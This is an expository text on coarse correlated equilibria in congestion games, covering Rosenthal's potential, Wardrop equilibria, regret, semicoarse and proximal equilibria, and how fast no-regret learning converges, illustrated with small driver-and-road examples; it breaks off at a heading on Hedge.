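# Coarse correlated equilibria in congestion games and the learning dynamics that reach them

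## Congestion games, equilibrium and regret: the basic definitions

A congestion game models people who share resources that get worse as more people use them. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the player's cost is the sum of the costs of those resources. The cost of a resource depends only on how heavily the players use it. Road traffic is the standard example, and data packets sharing the links of a communication network are another.

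In a congestion game, such as drivers choosing roads, each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Analysing such games therefore requires a notion of equilibrium, a pattern of play that nobody has reason to abandon. Notions of equilibrium differ in how far players can coordinate and in how a dissatisfied player may deviate. The loosest in common use is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over the players' joint choices under which no player could do better, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Much of the interest in it comes from the study of learning, because players who follow simple trial-and-error rules tend towards this kind of equilibrium, and often not towards any narrower kind.

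### Three drivers and three roads

Suppose three drivers leave the same suburb for the same town every morning, and three roads lead there. Roads A and B are short and narrow. A trip on either takes 10 minutes if one driver uses the road, 30 if two do, and 50 if all three do. Road C is long and wide, and takes 20 minutes however many drivers use it.

The general definition has the same parts. In the notation of Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, there is a finite set $E$ of resources and there are $N$ players. Player $i$ has a list $S_i$ of allowed strategies, each of them a subset of $E$. A joint choice $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$ names one strategy for every player, and the load $x_e(s)$ is the number of players whose strategy contains resource $e$. Each resource has a cost function $c_e$, so player $i$ pays

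$$c_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} c_e(x_e(s)).$$

Adding up what everyone pays gives the social cost:

$$C(s) = \sum_i c_i(s) = \sum_{e} x_e(s)\, c_e(x_e(s)).$$

In the commuting example, every strategy is a single road. On a real network, a strategy would be a sequence of road segments, and two routes might share a bridge. The usual assumption is that costs are never negative and never fall as the load rises.

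If all three drivers take road A, the social cost is 150 minutes. If each takes a different road, it is 40 minutes, lower than in any other arrangement. A driver considering a switch must count their own car in the new road's load. If road B already has one driver, a second driver's trip there would take 30 minutes, not 10. Games like this one, with finitely many players who each change the loads noticeably, are called atomic.

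### Rosenthal's potential

Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973, together with the function that makes them tractable. For each resource, add up its cost at load 1, at load 2, and so on up to the current load; then add the results over all resources:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{e \in E} \sum_{j=1}^{x_e(s)} c_e(j).$$

$\Phi$ is a potential, which means that whenever one player switches strategy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. For example, all three drivers could start on A, and two of them could then move, one after the other.

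| Drivers on A, B, C | Potential | Social cost | Mover's cost, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 0, 0 | 10 + 30 + 50 = 90 | 150 | |
| 2, 1, 0 | 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 | 70 | 50, then 10 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 | 40 | 30, then 20 |

The first move saves the mover 40 minutes and lowers the potential by 40; the second saves 10 minutes and lowers it by 10. The two changes are equal in any congestion game. When a player leaves a resource $e$ at load $x$, the sum loses its last term for that resource, $c_e(x)$, which was the player's cost there. When a player joins a resource $e$ at load $x$, the sum gains the term $c_e(x+1)$, which is the player's new cost there. Resources in both the old and the new strategy keep their loads, so they don't affect either change.

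The potential $\Phi$ differs from the social cost because a switch changes $\Phi$ only by its effect on the player who switches. The first move lowered the social cost by 80 because the two drivers who stayed on A gained as well, and $\Phi$ leaves out their gains. Leaving out effects on others makes $\Phi$ useful for predicting selfish behaviour, since every switch that helps the switcher lowers it. There are only finitely many joint choices, so a chain of such switches must stop, and it can stop only where no single player gains by moving.

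### From drivers to flows

With thousands of drivers, it is easier to treat traffic as a fluid. A nonatomic congestion game has a continuum of players, none of whom affects any load alone. The players are divided into populations, for instance one for each pair of origin and destination. In *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) write $\gamma^k$ for the size of population $k$ and $y^k_a$ for the flow on choice $a$, which is the amount of that population's traffic that takes it. A population's flows add up to $\gamma^k$. The load on a road is the total flow, from all populations, on the routes that contain it. The cost of choice $a$ is $c^k_a(y)$, where $y$ is the pattern of flows across all populations and choices.

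The equilibrium notion for this setting is older than congestion games. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, the traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop (1952) set out two criteria for how traffic divides among alternative routes. Under the equal-times criterion, journey times are equal on all the routes in use, and lower than a single vehicle would meet on any unused route. Under the minimum-average criterion, the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop thought the first "quite a likely one in practice", since traffic might settle where no driver could save time by changing route, and called the second the most efficient. In a hypothetical example with three routes, he found the difference between them "not very great".

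A flow that meets the equal-times criterion now goes by the name of Wardrop equilibrium. In symbols, for every population $k$ and every pair of choices $a$ and $b$,

$$y^k_a\, c^k_a(y) \le y^k_a\, c^k_b(y).$$

The condition holds trivially for choices that nobody makes, because the factor $y^k_a$ is then zero. When $y^k_a$ is positive, no choice available to that population can have a lower cost than $a$.

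*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) gives an example with two populations of size 1, each with its own origin, destination and three possible routes. The populations share one link, whose cost is three times the total load on it, so the best way for each population to split among its routes depends on how the other splits. At equilibrium, about 81 per cent of the first population takes one route and 19 per cent takes the route over the shared link, and both routes cost about 1.14. Nobody takes its third route, a direct road, because it would cost 2. The second population uses all three of its routes, at a cost of about 1.2 each.

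Rosenthal's sum carries over to flows as an integral:

$$\Phi(y) = \sum_{e \in E} \int_0^{x_e} c_e(u)\, du.$$

Moving a tiny amount of traffic $\delta$ from route $a$ to route $b$ changes $\Phi$ by about $\delta$ times the cost of $b$ minus the cost of $a$, as in the atomic case but with infinitesimal drivers. Krichene and colleagues call this function the Rosenthal potential. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) calls it the Beckmann potential, after Martin Beckmann, who with two colleagues in 1956 characterised Wardrop equilibria as its minimisers.

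When costs never fall with load, the integral version is convex, and the later theory of nonatomic games relies heavily on this convexity. For one resource, the integral is the area under the cost curve, which grows with load at a rate equal to the current cost. Since that rate never falls, the area is a convex function of load. Each load is a sum of flows, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so $\Phi$ is convex in the flows too.

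Because $\Phi$ is convex, any flow at which no small shift of traffic lowers $\Phi$ is a global minimum. Wardrop equilibria are the flows with this property, so they are exactly the minimisers of $\Phi$. There may be more than one, but together they form a single connected set. If costs rise strictly, all equilibria have the same loads, though they may divide the traffic differently among overlapping routes. In the three-driver game, the potential instead reaches its minimum of 40 at six separate joint choices, one for each way of giving every driver a different road.

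### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In an atomic game the classic notion is the Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses independently, possibly at random, and no single player can lower their expected cost by switching. If $p_i$ is player $i$'s probability distribution over strategies and $p_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, the condition is

$$c_i(p_i, p_{-i}) \le c_i(p_i', p_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } p_i'.$$

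The six arrangements with one driver on each road are Nash equilibria in which no driver randomizes. In another equilibrium, every driver chooses at random, taking A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 1/2. A driver on A then shares it with an average of 0.5 other drivers and expects a journey of 20 minutes, the same as on B or C, so nobody gains by switching. But 20 minutes each is a poor result, caused by drivers who keep choosing the same narrow road by chance.

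They could avoid the accidents by drawing lots. Suppose a dispatcher shuffles three sealed envelopes, containing A, B and C, and hands one to each driver. The average journey drops to 13⅓ minutes. A driver who opens an envelope and finds C may grumble, but the other two are on A and B, and barging in on either would take 30 minutes instead of 20. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, opened up this possibility of letting players' random choices depend on one another. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\pi$ over joint choices such that a player who learns their own part of the draw, and nothing more, never gains by doing something else. For every player $i$ and every pair of strategies $a$ and $b$,

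$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(a, s_{-i})\, c_i(a, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(a, s_{-i})\, c_i(b, s_{-i}).$$

Both sides cover only the draws in which player $i$ is recommended $a$. The player follows that recommendation on the left side and plays $b$ instead on the right, while the other players follow their recommendations on both sides.

Four years later Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, asked in which games correlation could not improve on a Nash equilibrium that gives every strategy some probability, and for this they allowed a wider range of correlation schemes than Aumann's. The coarse correlated equilibrium comes from that work. Its condition is a single comparison for each fixed alternative $b$:

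$$\sum_{s} \pi(s)\, c_i(s) \;\le\; \sum_{s} \pi(s)\, c_i(b, s_{-i}).$$

The left side is the player's average cost, over all draws, of following the scheme, and the right side is the average cost of playing $b$ every time.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ in when a player may deviate. In a correlated equilibrium, a driver sees the recommended road before deciding whether to follow it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the driver must either commit to following the recommendation before seeing it or choose a road without seeing it. Deviating after seeing the recommendation is the more powerful option because the recommendation gives the driver information about where the others are going.

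A change to the dispatcher's scheme shows this. On a random 40 per cent of mornings, the dispatcher puts C in all three envelopes, and on the rest shuffles A, B and C as before. A driver who always obeys averages 16 minutes. A driver who opts out and always takes A averages 18. The trip takes 10 minutes when both other drivers are on C, but on a shuffled morning there is a two-in-three chance that one of them is also on A. Always taking B also averages 18 minutes, and always taking C averages 20. No driver gains by opting out, so the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

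This scheme is not a correlated equilibrium. A driver who reads C in the envelope can infer that, with probability 2/3, everyone has C and the short roads are empty. Given that recommendation, switching to A takes 16⅔ minutes on average, while obeying takes 20. The scheme passes the coarse test only because that test averages over all recommendations, and the good ones make up for the bad one. In this family of schemes, drivers have no reason to disobey a recommendation if everyone is sent to C on at most a quarter of mornings, and no reason to opt out in advance if this happens on at most half.

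The example needs a third road because the tests coincide when there are only two strategies, since committing to A in advance makes a difference only on the mornings when the envelope says B.

The notions nest:

$$\text{Nash} \subseteq \text{correlated} \subseteq \text{coarse correlated}.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because the players choose independently, so a player learns nothing about the others from a recommendation, and following it is already optimal. Every correlated equilibrium is in turn a coarse correlated equilibrium, because summing the correlated-equilibrium inequalities for a given alternative $b$ over all recommendations $a$ gives the coarse inequality. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently is a Nash equilibrium.

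A wider notion of equilibrium can admit worse outcomes. These are usually measured by the price of anarchy, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. For the three drivers, it is 60/40, or 1.5, under all three notions. Each driver already takes 20 minutes on average in the independent random equilibrium, and no coarse correlated equilibrium can have a higher average for any driver, because road C always takes 20 minutes.

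For nonatomic games the definitions need some adjustment. Specifying what every member of a continuum of players knows is a daunting task, so Koessler and colleagues avoid it and work with a probability distribution $\mu$ over whole patterns of flow. A mediator draws a flow $y$ from $\mu$ and recommends choice $a$ to a randomly selected mass $y^k_a$ of population $k$. The distribution is a correlated Wardrop equilibrium if, for all $k$, $a$ and $b$,

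$$\int y^k_a\, c^k_a(y)\, d\mu(y) \le \int y^k_a\, c^k_b(y)\, d\mu(y),$$

and a coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium if, for all $k$ and $b$,

$$\int \sum_a y^k_a\, c^k_a(y)\, d\mu(y) \le \int \gamma^k\, c^k_b(y)\, d\mu(y).$$

The weight $y^k_a$ in the correlated version has the same role as the envelope, since a player is more likely to be told $a$ when the mediator sends more traffic there. The same flow $y$ appears on both sides of each inequality, whereas in the atomic game the deviating driver changed the loads. The sets are nested in the same order as before, with the set of probability distributions over Wardrop equilibria innermost.

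### Regret

None of these definitions involves time. Regret does: it measures how a player has fared over a run of repeated play. After $T$ rounds, in which the joint choices were $s^1, \dots, s^T$, player $i$'s regret is the total cost so far minus the total cost of the best single fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(s^t) - \min_{b \in S_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(b, s^t_{-i}).$$

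In a ten-morning example on the three roads, every driver takes C on four mornings. On the other six, the drivers go through the six ways of taking one road each. Each driver spends a total of 160 minutes driving. A driver who always took A, or always took B, would have spent 180 minutes, and one who always took C would have spent 200, so each driver's regret is 160 − 180 = −20 minutes.

A driver with perfect foresight could still have done better, by taking an empty short road on each of the four crowded mornings and finishing with a total of 120 minutes. Regret does not measure this, because its benchmark is a single choice kept throughout. The benchmark also holds the other players' choices fixed, although real drivers might have reacted to a rival who took A every day.

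A learning rule is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero or below, whatever the other players do. The guarantee therefore cannot depend on the others being sensible or using the same rule. James Hannan found in 1957 that rules with this property exist, and some authors still call it Hannan consistency. Hartline describes it as a relaxed notion of rationality, and in a sense a lower bound on it. A player who always responded optimally would satisfy it, but so do many players who fall well short of that.

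The empirical distribution of play assigns each joint choice a probability equal to the share of past rounds in which it occurred. For the ten mornings, it puts 40 per cent on everyone taking C and 10 per cent on each of the six one-to-a-road arrangements, the same probabilities as in the dispatcher's modified scheme. Dividing the 160 and 180 minutes by ten gives the averages of 16 and 18 from the coarse correlated condition. Because of this correspondence, no-regret play leads to coarse correlated equilibria.

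## What the set of coarse correlated equilibria contains when players are few

No-regret play leads to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so the more varied that set is, the less we can infer about traffic. Most of the variety disappears when each player controls a very small share of the traffic. With two or three drivers, the set is quite varied and includes behaviour that no sensible driver would continue.

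### A polytope of distributions

A distribution over joint choices assigns a probability to each joint choice. Three drivers with three roads have 27 joint choices, so there are 27 unknown probabilities, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The coarse condition adds one linear inequality for each player and each fixed choice, nine in all. The solutions form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and corners, like a polygon but in many dimensions.

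Correlated equilibria also form a polytope, but with more inequalities, because the condition must hold for each player and each pair of recommended and alternative choices. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) gives the general counts. With $n$ players and $m$ strategies each, there are $nm$ coarse inequalities and $nm(m-1)$ correlated ones. For the three drivers, these counts are 9 and 18.

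The polytope is never empty in a congestion game. Any joint choice that minimizes Rosenthal's potential is a Nash equilibrium, and the distribution that puts probability 1 on it satisfies every coarse inequality.

A polytope is also convex, so if two dispatchers each run a coarse correlated equilibrium, tossing a coin each morning to choose which one to follow gives another coarse correlated equilibrium. Mixing two Nash equilibria this way doesn't always give a Nash equilibrium. If the coin decides between two arrangements with one driver on each road, both drivers' choices depend on it, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to choose independently.

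*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) includes the observation that every game has a coarse correlated equilibrium that gives positive probability to at most $nm+1$ joint choices. The corners of the polytope have this property. With 27 unknowns, a corner needs 27 constraints that hold with equality. The total probability supplies one and the coarse inequalities supply at most nine, so at least 17 of the probabilities must be zero.

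The number of unknowns grows much faster than the number of inequalities. Twenty drivers with three roads each have about 3.5 billion joint choices but only 60 coarse inequalities. Learning rules can find some equilibrium without listing every joint choice, but finding a good one is harder. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) cites a proof by Barman and Ligett that it is NP-hard to compute a coarse correlated equilibrium with better total welfare than the worst one. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

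### Two drivers on three links

The case of two drivers choosing among three identical links is small enough to work out in full. Each driver incurs a cost of 1 when alone on a link and 2 when sharing it. We consider the following distribution.

| | Driver 2 on link 1 | Driver 2 on link 2 | Driver 2 on link 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 on link 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 1 on link 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
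| Driver 1 on link 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

A driver who always follows the recommendation has a delay of 2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 4/3. A driver who commits to either link in advance meets the other driver there with probability 1/3, so the average delay is also 4/3. No fixed choice does better than following the recommendation, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

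This distribution is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told "link 1" knows that the other driver is there too. Obeying costs 2, while moving to link 2 or link 3 costs 1.

Let $q$ be the probability of a collision in this game. Obeying costs a driver $1+q$ on average, and committing to link $k$ costs 1 plus the probability that the other driver is on $k$. A distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when each driver uses every link with probability at least $q$. A driver's three link probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3, and so $q$ is at most 1/3 in any coarse correlated equilibrium. The distribution in the table reaches that limit.

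In a correlated equilibrium, no diagonal entry of the table can be larger than any other entry in its row or column. Otherwise a driver told to take that link would be more likely to meet the other driver there than on some other link. Independent random choice, with 1/9 in every cell, meets this condition and also has a collision probability of 1/3. The stricter condition therefore allows the same total probability of collision, but that total can't all fall on one recommendation.

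Hartline has a similar example in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Half the time one player throws scissors and the other paper, and half the time the reverse. A player told to throw paper would lose by obeying and win by throwing rock, but a player who always threw rock would do no better on average than one who always obeyed.

### Why two strategies are not enough

Both examples need their third strategy, as the dispatcher's scheme needed a third road. Monnot and Piliouras proved that when each player has only two strategies, the coarse correlated and correlated equilibria coincide for any number of players.

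The proof is one cancellation. Call a player's strategies $A$ and $B$, and write $s$ for the other players' choices. The coarse inequality for always playing $B$ is

$$\sum_s \pi(A,s)\,c(A,s) + \sum_s \pi(B,s)\,c(B,s) \;\le\; \sum_s \pi(A,s)\,c(B,s) + \sum_s \pi(B,s)\,c(B,s).$$

The second sum is the same on both sides, because a player told $B$ plays $B$ either way. Removing it leaves

$$\sum_s \pi(A,s)\,c(A,s) \;\le\; \sum_s \pi(A,s)\,c(B,s),$$

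which is the correlated condition for a player told $A$ who considers switching to $B$. Exchanging the letters gives the other condition.

With three strategies, two recommendations remain in the same inequality after the cancellation, and a loss on one can offset a gain on the other. On the three links, a driver who always takes link 2 saves 1 when the recommendation is link 1 and loses 1 when it is link 3. Each happens a third of the time, so they sum to zero, and the coarse test doesn't detect the saving when link 1 is recommended.

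It follows that if every driver has just two routes, any no-regret rules lead to correlated equilibria, with no need for more elaborate learning.

### Equilibria made of dominated strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy costs less whatever the other players do. A correlated equilibrium never uses one, since a player told to play it would always lower their cost by switching. The coarse condition also rules out dominated strategies in one special case, when a single strategy strictly dominates all the others. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves, for very large populations, that the only coarse correlated equilibrium is then for everyone to play that strategy. The reasoning carries over to a few players, because committing to the dominant strategy lowers a player's cost whenever they would otherwise have played something else.

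Without such a strategy, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include dominated strategies. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives a two-player example in which the equilibrium recommends a strictly dominated strategy to one player a quarter of the time. In July 2026 Piliouras and colleagues showed that even congestion games whose cost functions are straight lines can have coarse correlated equilibria in which every player always plays a strictly dominated strategy.

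The example has two drivers and three resources. Two resources are links whose cost equals the number of drivers on them. The third is a toll that costs a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1/2, and gives the driver nothing in return. Each driver has four strategies: link 1, link 1 plus the toll, link 2, and link 2 plus the toll. The two strategies that include the toll are strictly dominated, because using the same link without it always costs $\varepsilon$ less.

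Suppose a coin flip assigns one driver to link 1 and the other to link 2, and both pay the toll every time. The drivers never share a link, so each has a cost of $1+\varepsilon$. A driver who instead always takes link 1 without the toll has it alone half the time and shares it half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, following the assignment costs 1.2, while the best fixed choice costs 1.5.

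The coin is worth half a unit to each driver because it prevents collisions, and a driver who commits to one link loses that benefit. The coarse condition compares obeying only with fixed choices, so it doesn't cover the obvious improvement of following the coin but skipping the toll. The waste can't grow without limit, because the bounds on social cost for such games apply to all coarse correlated equilibria. Every fixed choice is strictly worse than obeying, so the equilibrium survives small changes to the cost functions.

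Learning can also reach this equilibrium, but only with learning rules built for the purpose. The designer picks the target equilibrium in advance and writes it as a repeating schedule, here two rounds long. Each driver's rule stores that driver's part of the schedule and the costs the driver should observe in each round. The rule follows the schedule as long as the observed costs match the stored ones. At the first mismatch, it switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule.

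These rules satisfy the definition of no-regret learning. Against an unpredictable opponent, a driver switches to the fallback, and regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. When both drivers follow the scheduled rules with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each driver's regret is 0.2 after the first round, because always taking the current link would have cost 1 instead of 1.2. After two rounds it is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, and it stays negative afterward. The empirical distribution approaches the target at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, which is as fast as the best learning guarantees. The rules also need very little information, as neither driver has to know the other's costs.

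Monnot and Piliouras had already used the same device to show that suitable no-regret rules can come as close as desired to any coarse correlated equilibrium. So if we know only that the players' regret vanishes, we can't rule out any member of the set. But until play departs from the schedule, these rules use the costs only to check that it is being followed. They don't even need the threat of the fallback to keep the drivers paying the toll. The toll is a fixed charge, so if one driver stopped paying it, the other would see the same costs and carry on.

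Ordinary learning rules behave differently. Hedge, one of the best known, gives each strategy a weight and, after every round, multiplies that weight by a factor that falls exponentially in the strategy's cost. In the toll game, the weight on "link 1 plus the toll" shrinks relative to the weight on "link 1" by a factor of $e^{-\eta\varepsilon}$ per round, where the step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the rule reacts. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the strategy with the toll has about 1/22,000 of the weight of the version without the toll after 500 rounds.

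Nisan and Zerah (2026) proved in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that learners in any finite game almost never play strictly dominated strategies in the long run, provided they learn to avoid any strategy that has done worse than some particular alternative in almost every round so far. Such learners also come to avoid strategies that become dominated once the players have discarded the first ones. The result covers Hedge with a fixed or suitably shrinking step size, and any rule with vanishing swap regret. Swap regret compares a player's record with what would have happened if the player had replaced one strategy with another wherever it occurred.

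Vanishing regret alone is not enough for this. Nisan and Zerah constructed no-regret sellers that keep their prices arbitrarily far above the Nash level in a price competition game. The scheduled rules in the toll game fail the test for much the same reason. They keep using the tolled strategy even though it has done worse than the free one in every round.

### Semicoarse equilibria

The bad examples rely on specially written rules, but a standard rule can guarantee more than vanishing regret. Ahunbay and Bichler studied projected gradient descent, in which a player keeps a probability for each strategy. After every round, the player subtracts a small multiple of each strategy's cost from its probability, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. They showed that when all players do this with suitably decreasing step sizes, play approaches the semicoarse correlated equilibria,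 a smaller set than the coarse correlated equilibria.

In a semicoarse equilibrium, a player can't gain from either of two families of deviations:

- Choose some of the strategies, but not all. Whenever the recommendation is one of these, pick at random, with equal chances, among the remaining strategies. Otherwise obey.
- Arrange some strategies in a cycle. Whenever the recommendation is in the cycle, move to one of its two neighbours with equal chances. Otherwise obey.

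The first family includes every fixed choice: to commit to link 1, choose all the other strategies. A cycle may have just two members, in which case the deviation swaps them, so that a player told $a$ plays $b$ and a player told $b$ plays $a$. "Play $b$ when told $a$, and otherwise obey" is generally missing when there are three or more strategies. Semicoarse equilibria therefore lie between the other two notions:

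$$\text{correlated} \subseteq \text{semicoarse} \subseteq \text{coarse correlated}.$$

The restriction to these deviations comes from the way gradient descent moves. Suppose the steps are tiny and all of a player's probabilities $x$ stay positive. Then $x$ moves directly against the costs $c$, apart from a correction that keeps the total at 1. For a smooth function $h(x)$ whose gradient doesn't disturb that total, $h$ changes at the rate $-\nabla h(x)\cdot c$, which is also the saving from nudging $x$ in the direction $\nabla h(x)$. Averaged over a period $T$, this saving is

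$$\frac{h(x(T)) - h(x(0))}{T},$$

and it tends to zero because $h$ is bounded. The argument works only for deviations that are the gradient of some function, which forces a kind of symmetry between moves from $a$ to $b$ and moves back. When at least two players have more than two strategies, Ahunbay and Bichler showed that the list can't be extended to other linear deviations. For each one they found a game in which gradient learning runs in a cycle and the deviation would have paid.

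Both earlier examples fail the new test. On the three links, a driver who swaps links 1 and 2 never collides, so the average cost falls from 4/3 to 1. In the toll game, a driver who swaps "link 1 plus the toll" with "link 1" saves $\varepsilon$ half the time and loses nothing, because the scheme never recommends link 1 without the toll.

If one strategy always costs a fixed amount more than another, swapping the two lowers a player's expected cost whenever the player uses the worse one more often. A semicoarse equilibrium must therefore use the better strategy at least as often as the worse one. Even if the cost difference varies, the equilibrium can't use a dominated strategy without sometimes using the one that dominates it. So, unlike in the toll game, no player can play only dominated strategies.

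Semicoarse equilibria depend on how the modeller lists the strategies. Listing the same road twice makes no real difference to coarse or ordinary correlated equilibria, but it changes what "equal chances among the remaining strategies" means. Ahunbay and Bichler regard this as unavoidable because duplicating a strategy also changes the path gradient descent takes.

### How much dominated play remains

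The semicoarse condition limits dominated play without eliminating it. Piliouras and colleagues proved this with a small coordination game. If cost is 2 minus the payoff and the second player's strategies are suitably relabelled, their game becomes another toll game, in which driver 1 can pay a toll of 0.2 only on link 1 and driver 2 only on link 2. They considered this distribution:

| Probability | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Cost to each |
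| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | link 1 | link 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | link 1 plus toll | link 2 plus toll | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | link 2 | link 1 | 1 |

Driver 1 would save 0.04 on average by skipping the toll whenever the recommendation includes it, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. But every semicoarse deviation would leave driver 1 worse off. Swapping the tolled and free versions of link 1 saves the same 0.04 but adds 0.08 in tolls on the 40 per cent of occasions when driver 1 would have travelled free. Replacing the tolled version with an even chance of link 1 or link 2, both without the toll, saves 0.04 in tolls but loses 0.10 in collisions. The other eight deviations lose at least 0.24 each. The same analysis applies to driver 2.

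The share of dominated play can exceed 20 per cent with the same three joint choices. The swap requires the tolled row to be no more likely than the first row. A player must also gain nothing by committing to link 1 without the toll, which requires the last row to have at least a fifth of the tolled row's probability. Together, these conditions allow a tolled share of up to 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

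Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, proved a stronger guarantee for gradient descent. Their deviations act on a player's whole list of probabilities $x$. For a function $f$, which need not be smooth or convex, the deviation replaces $x$ by

$$\operatorname{prox}_f(x) \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{x'} \left\{ f(x') + \tfrac12 \lVert x' - x\rVert^2 \right\},$$

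a point that makes $f$ small without being too far from $x$. If $f$ is zero at one point and infinite everywhere else, the deviation is a fixed choice. Quadratic functions produce the semicoarse deviations. A distribution is a proximal correlated equilibrium if no deviation of this form helps any player, so every proximal equilibrium is also semicoarse.

Gradient descent reaches this smaller set without modification. With a well-chosen step size, any such deviation would have saved a player at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ in total over $T$ rounds, whatever the other players do. This is the same as the standard bound for ordinary regret, and it implies that play approaches proximal equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

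Piliouras and colleagues treat the proximal and semicoarse sets as identical and conclude that proximal equilibria can include dominated strategies too. Cai and colleagues state only that the proximal set lies inside the semicoarse set, and the difference matters for this example. Let $f$ be zero at "link 1" and "link 2" for driver 1 and infinite everywhere else. The deviation then leaves those two choices unchanged and sends "link 1 plus toll" to the nearer of the two. They are equally near, and the definition allows either. Choosing "link 1" gives the deviation in which driver 1 skips the toll and otherwise obeys, which saves 0.04.

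The distribution in the table is therefore semicoarse but not proximal. Treating the drivers' choices as independent random draws would not make it proximal, because each driver's choice fully determines the other's. When players do randomise, proximal deviations change their probabilities before the draw, so they can't apply only when a dominated strategy is drawn. The example doesn't show whether dominated play can persist in that case.

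## How no-regret learning produces a coarse correlated equilibrium, and how fast

The correspondence between regret and coarse correlated equilibrium is exact, and the proof takes one line.

Call a distribution a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) up to an error of $\varepsilon$ if no player could lower their average cost by more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to one fixed choice. Suppose that after $T$ rounds every player's regret is at most $R$. Then the empirical distribution $\pi_T$ is a CCE up to an error of $R/T$. Each past round has weight $1/T$ in $\pi_T$, so an average over $\pi_T$ is an average over rounds. For every player $i$ and every fixed choice $b$,

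$$\sum_s \pi_T(s)\,\bigl[c_i(s) - c_i(b, s_{-i})\bigr] = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl[c_i(s^t) - c_i(b, s^t_{-i})\bigr] \le \frac{R_i(T)}{T} \le \frac RT.$$

The first inequality is an equality when $b$ is the best fixed choice in hindsight, so the gap to equilibrium equals the largest regret among the players divided by $T$. Ha (2026) uses this identity in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* to turn regret bounds into convergence rates. One player with high regret is enough to keep the gap large.

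If all the players use no-regret rules, $R/T$ tends to zero and the empirical distribution approaches the set of CCE, but it need not converge to any one member of the set. The three drivers on roads A, B and C could keep one arrangement with a driver on each road for 1 morning, switch to another such arrangement for 10, return to the first for 100, and so on. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, so nobody's regret is ever positive. But at the end of each stretch after the first, the latest arrangement accounts for about 91 per cent of all mornings, so the empirical distribution keeps shifting between the two and never converges.

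### Realised choices and mixed strategies

Most learning rules give a player probabilities for the next round, known as a mixed strategy, and the player then draws a choice. This makes two averages possible, and Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, gives a convergence theorem for each. One is the empirical distribution of the choices the players actually drew. The other is the average of the mixed strategies,

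$$\bar\sigma_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_1^t \otimes \cdots \otimes x_n^t,$$

where $x_i^t$ is player $i$'s mixed strategy in round $t$ and $\otimes$ means that the players draw independently. To sample from $\bar\sigma_T$, pick a past round at random and then draw everyone's choice from that round's probabilities. The one-line proof works for $\bar\sigma_T$ too, with expected costs in place of actual ones.

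Players draw their actions independently within each round, but the joint distribution averaged over rounds can still be correlated. Suppose that on odd days driver 1 takes link 1 with probability 0.9 and driver 2 takes it with probability 0.1, and on even days they swap. They choose the same link on 18 per cent of days. Each driver uses link 1 half the time overall, and if they did so independently, they would choose the same link on 50 per cent of days. Averaging each driver's choices separately would lose this correlation, so the theorem applies only to the joint distribution.

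Chance also affects realised play. Suppose two drivers each toss a fair coin every day to choose between two identical links, where a link costs 1/2 to a driver alone on it and 1 to a driver who shares it. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, so $\bar\sigma_T$ has no error. In the realised sequence, though, one link will by chance have been emptier than the other, and each driver's regret for not having always taken it averages about $0.2\sqrt T$. After 100 days that is about 2, or 0.02 a day. The empirical distribution still converges with probability 1, but generally no faster than $1/\sqrt T$.

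### Hedge

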